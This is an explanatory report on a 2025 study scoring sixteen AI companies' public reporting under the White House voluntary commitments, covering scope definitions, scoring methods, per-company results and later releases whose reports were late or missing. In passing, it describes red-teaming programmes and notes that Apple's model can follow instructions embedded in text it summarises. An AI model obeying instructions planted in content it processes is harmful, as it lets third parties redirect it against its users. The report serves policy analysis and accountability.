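# Stanford's 2025 scoring of AI companies' public reporting under the White House commitments

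## What the companies promised to publish about their models

In July 2023, seven American AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House on how they would develop and release generative AI, which produces text, images or sound. Nine more companies had joined by the end of July 2024. In commitment six, the companies promised to report publicly on what their models can do, where they fail, and what people should and should not use them for.

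*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all sixteen companies on how well they had kept their commitments, using only documents the companies had published by the end of 2024. The four researchers, two at Stanford, one at Brown and one at Harvard, turned the commitments into thirty yes-or-no tests, seven of them for commitment six.

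### The text of commitment six

The wording comes from the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), which set out the July commitments in full. Commitment six consists of a heading and three sentences.

The companies promised to report the "capabilities, limitations, and domains of appropriate and inappropriate use" of a "model or system", and to discuss societal risks such as fairness and bias. A model is the trained network, while a system is the product around it, including its filters, standing instructions and interface. The "or" seems to let a company choose between them, so a developer that documents its chatbot but says little about the underlying model could still argue that it has met the commitment.

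According to its first sentence, commitment six is meant to help users understand the "known capabilities and limitations" of the AI they deal with, so the intended readers are users, not regulators or researchers. The word "known" limits the promise somewhat, because commitment six doesn't require companies to look for problems. Commitment one covers that search under red-teaming, or adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave).

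In the commitment's second sentence, companies agree to publish reports for "all new significant model public releases within scope". This wording limits which models need a report. A model that a company uses only internally is not a public release, a small update may not count as new, and the White House never defined "significant". The commitment also sets no deadline or minimum length, so neither a three-month delay nor a two-page report would by itself violate it.

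The third sentence lists four things that the reports "should include", which is slightly weaker than the "commit to publish" just before it. One is the safety evaluations the company has conducted, meaning its tests for dangerous abilities or harmful outputs. The White House made an exception for evaluations of dangerous capabilities, which companies are to include only "to the extent that these are responsible to publicly disclose", since a detailed account of how far a model got in helping to design a pathogen might help somebody design one. But the company alone judges what is responsible, and it does not have to mention that it has held anything back, so readers can't tell whether an evaluation was withheld or never took place.

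The exception does not extend to the other three items. Reports should cover significant performance limitations that affect where the model is fit for use. For example, a hospital in Delhi needs to know if a model is unreliable in Hindi. Reports should also include a "discussion" of the model's effects on societal risks such as fairness and bias, but they don't have to include measurements. For adversarial testing, they should give the results of the tests that the company ran to decide whether the model was fit for deployment, not just state that a red team tested it.

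Under commitment one, companies also promise to disclose their red-teaming and safety procedures in their "transparency reports", the White House's name for the documents that commitment six calls for. The full promise therefore covers how a company tests as well as what it finds. The fact sheet for the July announcement, the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), says the report "will cover both security risks and societal risks" and omits the commitment's exception for what is irresponsible to disclose.

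### Who signed

The companies signed in three rounds. Seven signed first, according to the July 2023 fact sheet. Eight more joined in a "second round" that September (White House, 2023), and Apple joined the following summer (White House, 2024).

| Date | Companies | Models that need a report |
|---|---|---|
| 21 July 2023 | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI | Those more powerful than the industry frontier |
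| 12 September 2023 | Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI, Stability AI | Those more powerful than the company's own most advanced model |
| 26 July 2024 | Apple | Not stated in the announcement |

The September group was more mixed than the other large group. Cohere develops language models for businesses and Stability AI makes image generators, but Palantir mainly sells data-analysis software, and Scale AI built its business on supplying training data to other developers. The September text, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), makes some allowance for this and adds a statement that "different AI actors have different responsibilities depending on their roles". Commitment six has the same wording in both texts, but the definition of scope changed, and with it the number of releases that need a report.

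### Two definitions of scope

In the July text, commitments that mention particular models apply only to generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". The White House explained this as more powerful than any model then released, including OpenAI's GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 2, Google's PaLM 2, Amazon's Titan and, for images, OpenAI's DALL-E 2.

Three days after the announcement, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2023), a Washington think tank, pointed out that the commitments covered only systems more capable than GPT-4 and apparently excluded more specialised systems as well. In *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, a post for the research organisation GovAI, Ee and O'Brien considered the explicit focus on frontier models one of the announcement's notable features.

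Which models need a report today depends on the word "current", which the White House left ambiguous. If it refers to July 2023, the threshold is still GPT-4, and nearly every large model that the leading companies now release exceeds it. If it refers to the date of each release, only a model that beats all its rivals needs a report, and a company that is always in second place could release models for years without publishing one.

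The September text covers a model if it is more powerful than the company's own "current most advanced model", rather than the industry's. This made a large difference for a company well behind the leaders, since a promise that might never have applied to it now applied to each new best model. The September wording also has gaps. A cheaper model that is weaker than the company's best needs no report, however many people use it. And because the comparison is with every model the company has "produced", including unreleased ones, a company that keeps a stronger model in-house could, if the text is read literally, release a weaker one without publishing a report.

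The two definitions give different results for IBM, which signed in September. In October 2024 it released Granite 3.0, which it called its "most advanced family of AI models to date" (IBM 2024). If that description is right, the strongest model in the family was more powerful than any earlier IBM model, so the September wording required a report, though the July wording would not have. The main models have 8 billion and 2 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), which is small for a language model. IBM claimed that they could match or beat similarly sized models, including those of Meta and the French company Mistral, but it advertised them as a cheap alternative to "large frontier models", not as more powerful than them. IBM did not discuss which definition applied, so these conclusions are inferred from its marketing, but the July result is the same whether the frontier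 means GPT-4 in 2023 or the best model on sale in October 2024.

It is less clear whether the wider September wording also bound the seven companies that had signed in July. There is no good evidence that it did, and the safer reading is that it did not. The September announcement presents commitments from eight new companies and mentions the July seven only as having already made theirs, with no hint that they signed again or accepted new terms. The September text names no companies. OpenAI reprinted the commitments on its website with the July definition, including the industry frontier and the list of models. This evidence is not conclusive. Wang and colleagues write that the White House "modified the scope of the commitments" when the eight new companies signed, which could suggest one revised promise for everybody. The White House also later spoke of the commitments of all fifteen companies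 as if they were a single set, and a company could have agreed to the new scope in private.

The meaning of "current" affects any scoring of the companies. If it means the moment of release, a July signatory could release a model that improves on its last one but trails a competitor's, and publish nothing about it without breaking the promise it signed.

Apple's position is less clear, because the White House announced only that Apple had "signed onto the voluntary commitments", without indicating which text. Ben Buchanan, the White House's special adviser on AI, told Tech Brew (2024) that the signature was a "natural outgrowth" of Apple's launch of its big AI products that June. Whether Apple owed any reports at all could depend on which text it signed. When Apple (2025) introduced new models a year later, it reported that human graders had rated the larger, server-based one below OpenAI's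 GPT-4o, which was by then a year old. Apple's model was therefore not beyond the industry frontier of 2025, though it may well have been the best that Apple had made.

### Model cards and system cards

The White House asked for "reports" but didn't specify their form. Most developers already had a suitable format, the model card. Margaret Mitchell, then at Google, and her colleagues had proposed it in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019). They wanted every trained model to come with a short document describing its intended uses, its limits and its test results, broken down where relevant by group, such as age or skin type. Model cards are often compared to nutrition labels on food.

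A system card is usually longer and describes a model as released to the public, including its safeguards and the safety tests that informed the decision to release it. OpenAI published one for GPT-4 in March 2023, four months before the White House announcement, and its contents were close to what companies promised in commitment six. It described what outside experts found when they tried to get dangerous or biased answers from the model, and what OpenAI did about it.

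The documents' names don't reliably show what they contain. Wang and colleagues consulted documents including a system card for OpenAI's o1, a model card for Anthropic's Claude 3 family with a later addendum, and what Amazon calls "service cards" for its Nova models. Anthropic's addendum has the kind of results on catastrophic risks that one might expect in a system card.

Both kinds of card are older than the promise, so a card released after July 2023 is weak evidence that the promise had any effect. OpenAI and Google were publishing such documents before the White House asked them to. Wang and colleagues recognize this problem and recommend that companies making future commitments publish an account of what they did for each one, partly so that outsiders can see whether anything changed. The study's scores measure what a company had disclosed by the end of 2024, regardless of why it disclosed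 it.

### How long the promise lasts, and who checks it

In the same clause in both texts, the companies "intend" to keep the commitments until regulations "covering substantially the same issues" are in force. In July the White House presented the commitments as a first step towards binding obligations, so it presumably did not expect them to last very long.

President Biden signed an executive order on AI in October 2023, and President Trump rescinded it in January 2025. Wang and colleagues note that this did not undo the companies' commitments. Some jurisdictions have since passed laws that require reports of this kind, and a company might now argue that its promise has expired, at least where such a law applies to it. The clause does not specify whose regulations count or how close "substantially the same" has to be. OpenAI wants Congress to pass mandatory national safety requirements,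 arguing that the prospect of AI speeding up its own development calls for more than voluntary commitments.

The White House created no mechanism to monitor the companies and set no penalty for doing nothing. During the September round, the Deccan Herald reported that the measures were not regulations and that the government would not enforce them. When Apple signed later, Tech Brew wrote of scepticism about the pledges' "lack of teeth".

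Relying on public evidence is less of a problem for scoring commitment six than for the other seven. A company may have excellent protection against insider threats and never mention it publicly, since it did not promise to, and Wang and colleagues accept that some of their low scores on the other commitments could be due to undisclosed good practice of this kind. Commitment six is a promise to report publicly, so if a release was within scope and the public cannot find a report on it, the company has not kept the commitment.

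## How the study scored public documents

The White House attached no tests to the commitments, so Wang and colleagues wrote their own. They took thirty excerpts word for word from the text and turned each into a yes-or-no test, called an indicator. A company scored 1 if the researchers found public documents showing that it had done what the excerpt describes, and 0 otherwise. The approach comes from the Foundation Model Transparency Index, an earlier project that scored AI developers on a hundred indicators of openness.

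### Gathering the documents

The researchers used only what each company had deliberately published about itself, gathered up to 31 December 2024. They left out press reports, leaks and outside analyses, partly for fairness, so that each company controlled its score by deciding what to publish.

Others who checked on the commitments asked the companies directly. For the first anniversary, the journalist Melissa Heikkilä of MIT Technology Review contacted the seven original signatories and heard back from all but Inflection. In December 2024 the Brennan Center (2025), a policy institute at New York University, emailed Amazon asking for a statement on its progress, for a planned report on every signatory.

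Wang and colleagues first searched manually for each company's main documents on its generative AI: technical reports, model cards, blog posts, product policies and safety frameworks. To supplement this search, they then wrote a script that queried Perplexity, an AI search service, once for each of the 480 pairs of company and indicator. In each query, they asked what the company had done since the beginning of 2023 that might fit the indicator's text, and requested links. They checked every linked document for relevance themselves, and reviewed hundreds of documents in total.

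The query went back to the start of 2023, more than six months before any company signed the commitments, so a document could earn a point without being a response to them. Scale AI received a point for an acceptable-use policy from 2022.

The December cut-off may also be a little less firm than it sounds. The study's references give May 2025 access dates for several live web pages, including the model card for Meta's Llama 3.3, and companies can edit such pages. The researchers may only have been rechecking their links, but readers can't be sure the wording was the same in December.

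### Scoring the 480 pairs

Two of the researchers independently scored all 480 pairs, giving a source and a quotation for each score. They agreed on 363, or 75.6%. All four researchers then discussed the remaining 117 and agreed on a final score for each.

Wang and colleagues call this "substantial agreement", which seems generous. The final scores are split almost evenly between ones and zeros, so two people scoring at random would agree about half the time. The actual rate is roughly midway between that and perfect agreement. The researchers attribute the disagreements mainly to the commitments' ambiguous wording and to large differences in how much detail the companies publish. The rate covers all eight commitments, and it may have been higher for commitment six, where most of the tests are more concrete than, for example, whether a company "advances privacy".

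The researchers developed the detailed criteria for each indicator as they scored, in response to their disagreements. This probably made the final scores more consistent, but it also means they settled some criteria after seeing the companies' documents. They published every final score with a short justification and references, so outsiders can check each one.

### The seven tests for commitment six

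| Indicator | What a company must do to pass |
|---|---|
| Capabilities | Publicly document what its flagship model and system can do |
| Limitations | Document limitations specific to its own model and systems, not to AI in general |
| Appropriate use | Publicly report the intended uses |
| Inappropriate use | Publicly disclose unintended and prohibited uses |
| Safety evaluations | Publish evaluations that target severe risks, such as CBRN threats and child safety, not just toxicity and bias |
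| Societal risks | Describe the model's effects on risks such as fairness and bias |
| Adversarial testing | Publish the results of adversarial tests of whether the model was fit for deployment |

To pass the limitations test, a company has to explain where its own model falls short. A general warning that language models sometimes make things up earns no credit. Apple failed because it discussed a limitation of using language models as graders, not one specific to its own models.

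The criterion for safety evaluations is stricter than the commitment. A company scores zero if it published nothing on risks as severe as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) ones, but commitment six covers only the evaluations a company has "conducted". A company that tested its model only for toxicity and published every result would have kept this part of the commitment as written and still scored zero. A company that ran CBRN tests but withheld the results because disclosing them would be irresponsible would apparently also score zero, even though the commitment allows this. A zero on this indicator is therefore weaker evidence of a broken commitment than a zero on most of the others.

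The adversarial-testing criterion follows the commitment more closely, since the companies did promise "results". To pass, a company must report what the testing found, not just describe the method or mention that outsiders took part. Google's report on its Gemini models mentions three types of external testing but not their results, so Google failed the criterion.

The study's criteria are looser than the text of the commitments in one respect. The companies promised a report for each significant new release, but the study counts information from anywhere in a company's public documents. Several companies passed the inappropriate-use test with general terms of service or a usage policy that covers all their products. A user who wanted the same information would have to piece it together from a technical report, a model card and a legal page.

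All seven indicators count equally, so each is worth about 14 percentage points of a company's score on commitment six. Appropriate use and inappropriate use are separate indicators, although they come from a single phrase in the commitment, so together they count twice as much as safety evaluations. A company can therefore score 57% by describing its model's capabilities, limitations, and appropriate and inappropriate uses, without publishing any safety evaluations.

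### Why commitment six suits this method

Commitment six is a promise to publish, so a missing document counts against the company. On the other seven commitments, a zero may mean only that a company didn't disclose its practices, and Wang and colleagues give two legitimate reasons for not disclosing them. A company might have security reasons not to describe how it protects its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and it may not be free to disclose what it has shared with a government.

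For the same reason, asking companies about their progress would add less here than elsewhere. A private assurance from Amazon might be informative about its security, but it can't replace a public report. At most, Amazon could point to a report the search had missed.

The study could have given a company a zero for a report it had published. The researchers accept that their collection is not exhaustive, because companies withdraw old documents from their websites and place others several layers deep. A company whose report was hard to find arguably has little defence, since a document that a determined search misses is unlikely to help the users it was promised to. A zero would be somewhat unfair to a company whose report was easy to find on release day but later disappeared.

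### One model per company

When an indicator concerns a particular model, the researchers scored the company's flagship, the model they judged most "salient and/or capable", drawing on the company's public descriptions. For companies that generally do not build models, they chose a product instead.

| Flagship | Company |
|---|---|
| AIP | Palantir |
| Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models | Apple |
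| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new) | Anthropic |
| Command R+ | Cohere |
| Donovan | Scale AI |
| Firefly Image 3 | Adobe |
| Gemini 1.0 | Google |
| Granite 3.0 | IBM |
| Inflection 3.0 / Pi 3.0 | Inflection |
| Llama 3.3 | Meta |
| Nemotron-4 340B | Nvidia |
| Nova | Amazon |
| o1 | OpenAI |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | Stability AI |
| XGen | Salesforce |

The companies promised reports for all significant new releases within scope, but the study scored only one flagship model per company, so the scores can't establish whether they kept that promise. A company could publish an excellent system card for its flagship and nothing for its next three models, and it would score the same as if it had documented all four. The flagship is also likely to be the model that a company documents best, so the scores may flatter some companies.

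Wang and colleagues scored only flagship models because the commitments focus on leading models and because many companies build most of their AI products on their flagship or its derivatives. They acknowledge that other models may also be within scope. These are good reasons to start with the flagship, but they don't make up for leaving out the other releases.

Some of the study's choices of model are also odd. Each flagship was supposed to be current at the end of 2024, but the study used Gemini 1.0 for Google, which had by then replaced it with Gemini 1.5. For Salesforce, the researchers took capabilities and limitations from the report on XGen-7B. Salesforce had released that model before signing the commitments in September 2023, so the promise to report on new releases did not cover it.

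The researchers also didn't always use documents about the flagship model. They credit Google with reporting Gemini's intended uses, but they cite the model card for Gemma, a separate family of models whose weights Google lets anyone download. They also cite a Gemma policy for prohibited uses. This may be a citation error, and Google might have earned both points with its Gemini documents, but the cited documents don't support those points for Gemini.

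### Flagships that may have been out of scope

The version of the White House commitments that Microsoft and Meta signed in July 2023 covered only models more powerful than the industry frontier. The study treated Phi-4 and Llama 3.3, both released in December 2024, as their flagship models. Phi-4 is a small model, and Meta presented Llama 3.3 as a cheaper way to get roughly the performance of its much larger Llama 3.1. If the frontier means the best model available at the time of release, neither model exceeded it, so the companies did not have to report on them. If it means the frontier in July 2023, which was GPT-4, Llama 3.3 was probably covered and Phi-4 is debatable.

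The researchers did not check whether each flagship met the definition its developer had accepted. The White House named GPT-4 and the others as the level a new model had to exceed, so the researchers' argument that the July text "explicitly named several companies' flagship models" does not show that those models met the definition. Meta's and Microsoft's scores still measure how well they documented a prominent model, but a zero for either company does not show that it broke its promise.

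### What a yes-or-no score leaves out

A couple of sentences about a model's weaknesses can earn the same one point as a thorough account. A report published months after a model's release also counts the same as one published on release day, as long as it was out by the end of 2024. Publishing late may not break the commitment, but users who relied on the model in the meantime had no report.

Wang and colleagues concede that yes-or-no indicators are "potentially reductive", but chose them to make scoring simpler and less subjective. They suggest that others could use the published data to build a more complex scale. Such a scale could measure quality to some extent, because the data includes references to the original documents. To measure timing, someone would first have to collect the release date of each model and the publication date of each report.

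The simpler format did not remove all the subjectivity. OpenAI failed the limitations test because its system card for o1 lacks a "comprehensive description" of limitations, although the criterion asks only that they be specific to the model. Google passed the same test with "a short section" at the end of its technical report. On societal risks, the researchers gave OpenAI credit for assessing CBRN risks and effects on different occupations, but gave Meta none for its tests on CBRN, cybersecurity and child safety, because these did not cover fairness and bias. The work on occupations might justify OpenAI's point, but CBRN testing should have counted for both companies or for neither. With only seven indicators, one such decision can change a company's place in the ranking, so a one-point gap between two companies means little.

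### Differences between versions

The average overall score for all eight commitments varies slightly between versions of the study. It is 52% in the preprint's full text and in the listing for NeurIPS 2025, a machine-learning conference, but 53% in the abstract posted with the preprint. Wang and colleagues also published an abridged version at an AI ethics conference, with 54% in the abstract and 53.3% in the results section. A table in the preprint weights the eight commitments equally instead of the thirty indicators, which lowers the average to 48%.

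Palantir seems to account for part of the change. In the preprint's appendix, the researchers pass Palantir on all three indicators for the security of model weights because it is not a frontier developer, but they still list it at 0% on that commitment in their summary table. Those three points would exactly explain the rise in the commitment's average from 16.7% in the preprint to 22.9% in the conference version. Commitment six shows no sign of a similar change. Both versions highlight the same two indicators for it, capabilities and inappropriate use, and report the same results for them.

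## What the scoring found at the sixteen companies

The sixteen companies earned 72 of a possible 112 points on commitment six, an average of 64%. Only Anthropic passed all seven tests, and Apple passed one. Of the eight commitments, only watermarking had a higher average, and half of the companies got full marks on it automatically because their models don't make images or sound.

The table totals the scores Wang and colleagues gave on each test. It separates the four tests on describing a model (capabilities, limitations, appropriate use and inappropriate use) from the three on its risks (safety evaluations, societal risks and adversarial testing).

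| Company | Model or product | Description (of 4) | Risks and tests (of 3) | Total (of 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new) | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| Amazon | Nova | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Google | Gemini 1.0 | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| IBM | Granite 3.0 | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Nvidia | Nemotron-4 340B | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Cohere | Command R+ | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Meta | Llama 3.3 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Microsoft | Phi-4 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
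| OpenAI | o1 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Salesforce | XGen | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Stability AI | Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Adobe | Firefly Image 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Inflection | Inflection 3.0 / Pi 3.0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Palantir | AIP | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Scale AI | Donovan | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Apple | Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, took the top six places in the ranking across all eight commitments. On commitment six, IBM and Nvidia, which are not members, scored higher than three of them: Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The companies that signed in July 2023 also had a smaller lead over the September group on this commitment, averaging 76% against 61%, compared with 69% against 45% across all eight.

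### Companies described their models but rarely their test results

| Indicator | Companies that passed (of 16) |
|---|---|
| Capabilities | 16 |
| Inappropriate use | 15 |
| Limitations | 12 |
| Appropriate use | 12 |
| Societal risks | 7 |
| Safety evaluations | 5 |
| Adversarial testing | 5 |

The companies earned 55 of 64 points (86%) for describing their models but only 17 of 48 (35%) for reporting on risks and tests, according to totals calculated from the study's tables. Seven of the sixteen earned no points for risks and tests.

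Wang and colleagues think market forces explain why every company reports capabilities, since a company has to tell customers what its product does in order to sell it. The test was also easy to pass. Adobe passed with a press release about Firefly Image 3, and Inflection with examples of prompts and its model's answers.

Companies also benefit from listing prohibited uses, because it makes it easier to cut off a customer who misuses the product. Of the fifteen companies that met this criterion, nine did so with a usage policy, a licence or terms of service, and the other six with a document about the model. Most companies would probably have published such terms without a promise to the White House. Publishing test results has less obvious commercial value, and bad results could put customers off.

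Scale AI tests other companies' models as a business. It red-teamed OpenAI's GPT-4 and published a benchmark on knowledge relevant to weapons of mass destruction. But the researchers found no safety evaluations or account of limitations for Donovan, Scale AI's own product for military and intelligence planning.

OpenAI scored highest overall, with 25 of the 30 points, but two of the five points it missed were for basic description, one for limitations and one for appropriate use. Its usage policies list what customers may not do with its models, but the researchers found no statement of what o1 is meant for. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got full marks on risks and tests.

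### Adversarial testing without results

Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta described how they had tried to make their models misbehave, but according to Wang and colleagues none published the results. The four differed in how much they disclosed about their methods, and Amazon's account is unusually detailed.

*The Amazon Nova Family of Models* (2025), which the study cites in a 2024 version, describes more than 300 attack techniques that Amazon's staff developed. ActiveFence, a safety contractor, wrote over 9,700 adversarial prompts. The consultancy Deloitte asked the model 30 questions to see whether it could help someone develop or use a biological weapon. A group at Carnegie Mellon University tested its knowledge of hazardous chemicals, and Nemesys Insights, a firm that studies national security risks, ran exercises on radiological and nuclear threats with eight experts.

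Amazon gives almost no outcomes for any of this. It says Deloitte looked further into the questions where the model had replied with "potentially concerning information", so there were presumably some such replies. But it does not say how many there were, how serious they were, or whether the released model would still give them.

The same pages earned Amazon a point for safety evaluations because the researchers credited it with evaluating CBRN threats. The commitment's wording partly supports this, since companies committed to reporting the safety evaluations "conducted" but the "results" of adversarial testing. Still, readers can't learn from a list of tests whether Nova could help someone build a weapon. Amazon has since disclosed more about a newer model. *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (Krishna, Memelli and colleagues, 2026) reports core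 findings on severe risks.

A company did not have to publish much to pass. Microsoft passed on adversarial testing with a single paragraph in its *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024), which gives little detail but tells readers something about how the model did. Microsoft's red team spent two weeks on the model, found that it behaved much like the earlier Phi-3 family, and identified "several risky behaviors". Microsoft doesn't name them, but it addressed them with more training. It also reports that Phi-4 resisted a wide range of attacks, including jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's safety training), and that further red-teaming is needed.

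### Safety evaluations without severe risks

IBM, Microsoft and Nvidia published safety evaluations but scored zero for them because the researchers found no results on CBRN threats. Cohere scored zero because it had tested only for toxicity and bias. Apple also scored zero, although the researchers noted that it had published safety evaluations.

Microsoft's zero is the most debatable. The study's criterion names child safety, alongside CBRN threats, as an example of a severe risk, and one of the tests in the *Phi-4 Technical Report* includes simulated conversations about child grooming. However, Microsoft combines the results with those for six other topics, such as conspiracy theories and illegal advice, and reports that 7.3% of the model's responses overall were at least slightly harmful. That figure doesn't show how the model handled grooming, so the zero is reasonable, if a little strict.

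If publishing any safety evaluation were enough to earn the point, Apple, Cohere, IBM, Microsoft and Nvidia would each gain one. The number of companies earning it would double to ten, and the average score on commitment six would rise from 64% to 69%. IBM and Nvidia would tie with Anthropic at seven points, and OpenAI would fall from joint sixth to joint eighth.

Under this looser test, companies would still have only 46% of the points for risks and tests, so the gap between description and testing would remain. That figure is slightly high because it counts Cohere's bias results twice, as they had already earned the company a point for societal risks. The looser test is closer to what the companies promised, but the study's version is more useful to anyone worried about catastrophic misuse.

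### Scores that don't fit the documents

Wang and colleagues gave a short reason and a source for nearly every score, but in several cases these don't match the original documents or how the researchers treated other companies.

The researchers applied the limitations test inconsistently. They passed Cohere because its model card lists the languages its model supports, which implies that the model may do badly in others. That is far less than the "comprehensive description" they wanted from OpenAI.

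Microsoft passed the same test for the wrong reason. The researchers credited it with disclosing limited skill scope, bias in generation-based benchmarks and the limitations of multiple-choice tasks, but the *Phi-4 Technical Report* describes these as weaknesses of the benchmarks that developers use to test models, not of Phi-4. One of them, the bias that arises when a language model grades another's answers, resembles the general limitation for which Apple received no credit. Microsoft still deserved the point because a later section of the report covers Phi-4's own weaknesses. The model sometimes generates a fictional biography when asked about a made-up name, has trouble with strict formatting instructions, and can wrongly rank 9.9 below 9.11.

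The criterion on societal risks asks companies to describe their model's effects. The researchers found "no relevant evidence" for Microsoft, but its report gives results from tests of harmful content that cover hate and fairness, and acknowledges that Phi-4 can still reproduce or amplify biases. Amazon met the criterion, although its Nova report says less about the model's effects. The report names public datasets that Amazon used to measure bias and toxicity, and describes red-teaming on hate speech, political misinformation and extremism, but its section on responsible AI contains no scores.

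CBRN testing helped OpenAI earn a point, but it earned Meta nothing on the same criterion. Meta would have six points if both companies had passed, and OpenAI would have four if both had failed.

Apple's single point looks too low. In its technical report, *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models*, Apple discloses that its on-device model is prone to following instructions or answering questions in a text it should be summarising. This limitation matters to anybody who relies on the model to summarise email, although Apple added training examples to reduce the problem. Apple also says in the report that it built its models for features such as summaries of emails, messages and notifications. The researchers found no evidence that Apple had reported appropriate uses, but they gave Palantir and Scale AI credit for comparable descriptions of their products.

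The researchers gave Apple zero for adversarial testing because it described its red-teaming methods without results. But in their note on Apple's safety evaluations, they write that it reported its models' response rate to adversarial prompts and human ratings of how harmful the output was, which seem to be results of adversarial testing.

Apple's other two zeros, for documenting uses and societal risks, are easier to defend. Apple published a list of harms to look for, with 12 categories and 51 subcategories, including discrimination, but the list doesn't describe the model's effects. It isn't a list of prohibited uses either, since Apple notes that it doesn't always block content in these categories.

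Google and Salesforce may have scored too high. The researchers cited documents on Gemma for two of Google's six points, and Google would have four without them. Salesforce's four points come from two products. The report on XGen-7B covers capabilities and limitations, while the model cards for Einstein, Salesforce's AI product line for businesses, cover appropriate and inappropriate uses. The documents cited for either product alone would earn only two points.

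Anthropic's full marks also depend on more than one document, which seems fair. The researchers took limitations and uses from the Claude 3 family's model card, and test results from the Claude 3.5 addendum. An addendum is meant to be read with the original, so a developer doesn't need to repeat warnings that still apply. But readers have to assume that the older warnings still describe the newer model.

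The researchers scored Palantir's AIP platform on public reporting, although they had excused it from the tests on securing model weights. This is partly defensible, because a platform's users also need to know its limits. But if Palantir had released no model within the scope of the September text, it had no obligation to report, and its three points measure how well it documented a product rather than whether it kept its commitment.

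Leaving Palantir aside, six decisions to withhold a point look too harsh: three for Apple and one each for Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Six decisions to award a point look too generous: two each for Google and Salesforce and one each for Amazon and OpenAI. Reversing only the harsh decisions would raise the average to 70%, and reversing only the generous ones would lower it to 59%. These judgments therefore have a fairly small effect on the average, but they matter more for the positions of individual companies. Apple would have four points instead of one, and Google would also have four without its two doubtful points.

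### Press checks in 2024

Journalists had looked at the commitments before the study's cut-off, mostly by asking companies and outside experts. The companies tended to be positive about their own progress. In November 2024, *We follow safety commitments, say US AI players. But is self-regulation enough?* (Miller, 2024) reported that the companies said they were working to fulfil the commitments and informing the government and the public about risks. Meanwhile, former employees and board members were warning lawmakers about the same companies.

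A company's account of how it met a commitment can also differ from the commitment's wording. Meta claimed to have met the separate commitment on information sharing by publishing material on what its models can and can't do. Wang and colleagues counted this material towards public reporting, but gave no credit for information sharing because they required companies to share something beyond what was already public.

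According to Wang and colleagues, MIT Technology Review's July 2024 survey of the original signatories found evidence of technical work such as red-teaming and watermarking, and of investment in safety research, but less evidence of progress on public reporting. In the study, public reporting had the second-highest average. The apparent difference could come from the four descriptive tests, because companies can pass most of them with ordinary product documents that a journalist wouldn't see as progress.

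In the same article, Rishi Bommasani, who later co-wrote the study, doubted that the promise had changed the companies' behaviour. *The Amazon Nova Family of Models* does describe Amazon's outside red-teaming as being in accordance with its commitment to the White House. But that is Amazon's own explanation, and it concerns the decision to test, not the decision to publish.

Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, another check from the first anniversary, came closer to the study's findings on commitment six. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who tracks AI companies' safety work, thought most companies were technically meeting most of the commitments, but often weakly. Grant Fergusson of EPIC, a digital policy advocacy group, complained that even when companies claimed to have red-teamed their models thoroughly, "we don't actually know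 the results of their red teaming". Five months later, at the study's cut-off, the researchers credited only five of the sixteen companies with publishing such results.

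## Model releases with missing, late or thin reports

Wang and colleagues scored one model per company at the end of 2024, so they did not examine most releases. Several models released in 2025 and 2026 had no report of their own, or got one only weeks later.

The table lists six releases by three companies. Muse Spark 1.1 is included for contrast because Meta published a full report on it the day it came out. All six models were more powerful than GPT-4, so they all needed a report if "current industry frontier" in the July wording means the frontier of July 2023. The last two columns cover the other readings. OpenAI, Google and Meta all signed in July, so the last column matters only if the September wording also bound them.

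| Release | Released | Report dated | Beyond the industry frontier at release? | Beyond the company's own best? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI deep research | 2 February 2025 | 25 February 2025 | Probably | Unclear |
| Google Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | 16 April 2025, longer report in June | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI GPT-4.1 | 14 April 2025 | None | No | No |
| OpenAI GPT-5.4 Pro | 5 March 2026 | None of its own | Arguably | Arguably |
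| Meta Muse Spark | 8 April 2026 | 28 April 2026 | Probably not | Probably |
| Meta Muse Spark 1.1 | 9 July 2026 | 9 July 2026 | Unclear | Probably |

These cases are not a representative sample, because journalists and safety researchers watch OpenAI, Google and Meta closely but might not notice a missing report from Salesforce or Stability AI. Free Systems' *Model Cards*, an independent index from late 2026, has 21 cards from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, and none from the other twelve signatories. The index includes only models that have cards, so it can't show how often companies fail to publish them.

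### Reports that came weeks late

Deep research is an OpenAI tool that consults dozens of websites and writes up what it finds. OpenAI launched it for subscribers paying $200 a month and published the system card 23 days later, on the day it extended access to those paying $20 (Willison, 2025, *Deep research System Card*). A petition, *Demand for Immediate Release of OpenAI's Deep Research System Card*, asked why OpenAI was delaying safety documentation for a tool people were already using.

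OpenAI explains in its *Deep research System Card* that it used the time before the wider release for more human and automated testing of some risks. The extra testing is a reason to publish the final results later, but OpenAI could have published its existing results at launch.

Deep research ran on an early version of o3, a model OpenAI had announced but not yet released, so it was probably beyond the industry frontier. But it was a specialised tool, and the July definition concerns overall power. The September wording also counts unreleased models, so deep research would have to be compared with o3 itself, which might have been better. Commitment six sets no deadline, so the late report didn't break it as written.

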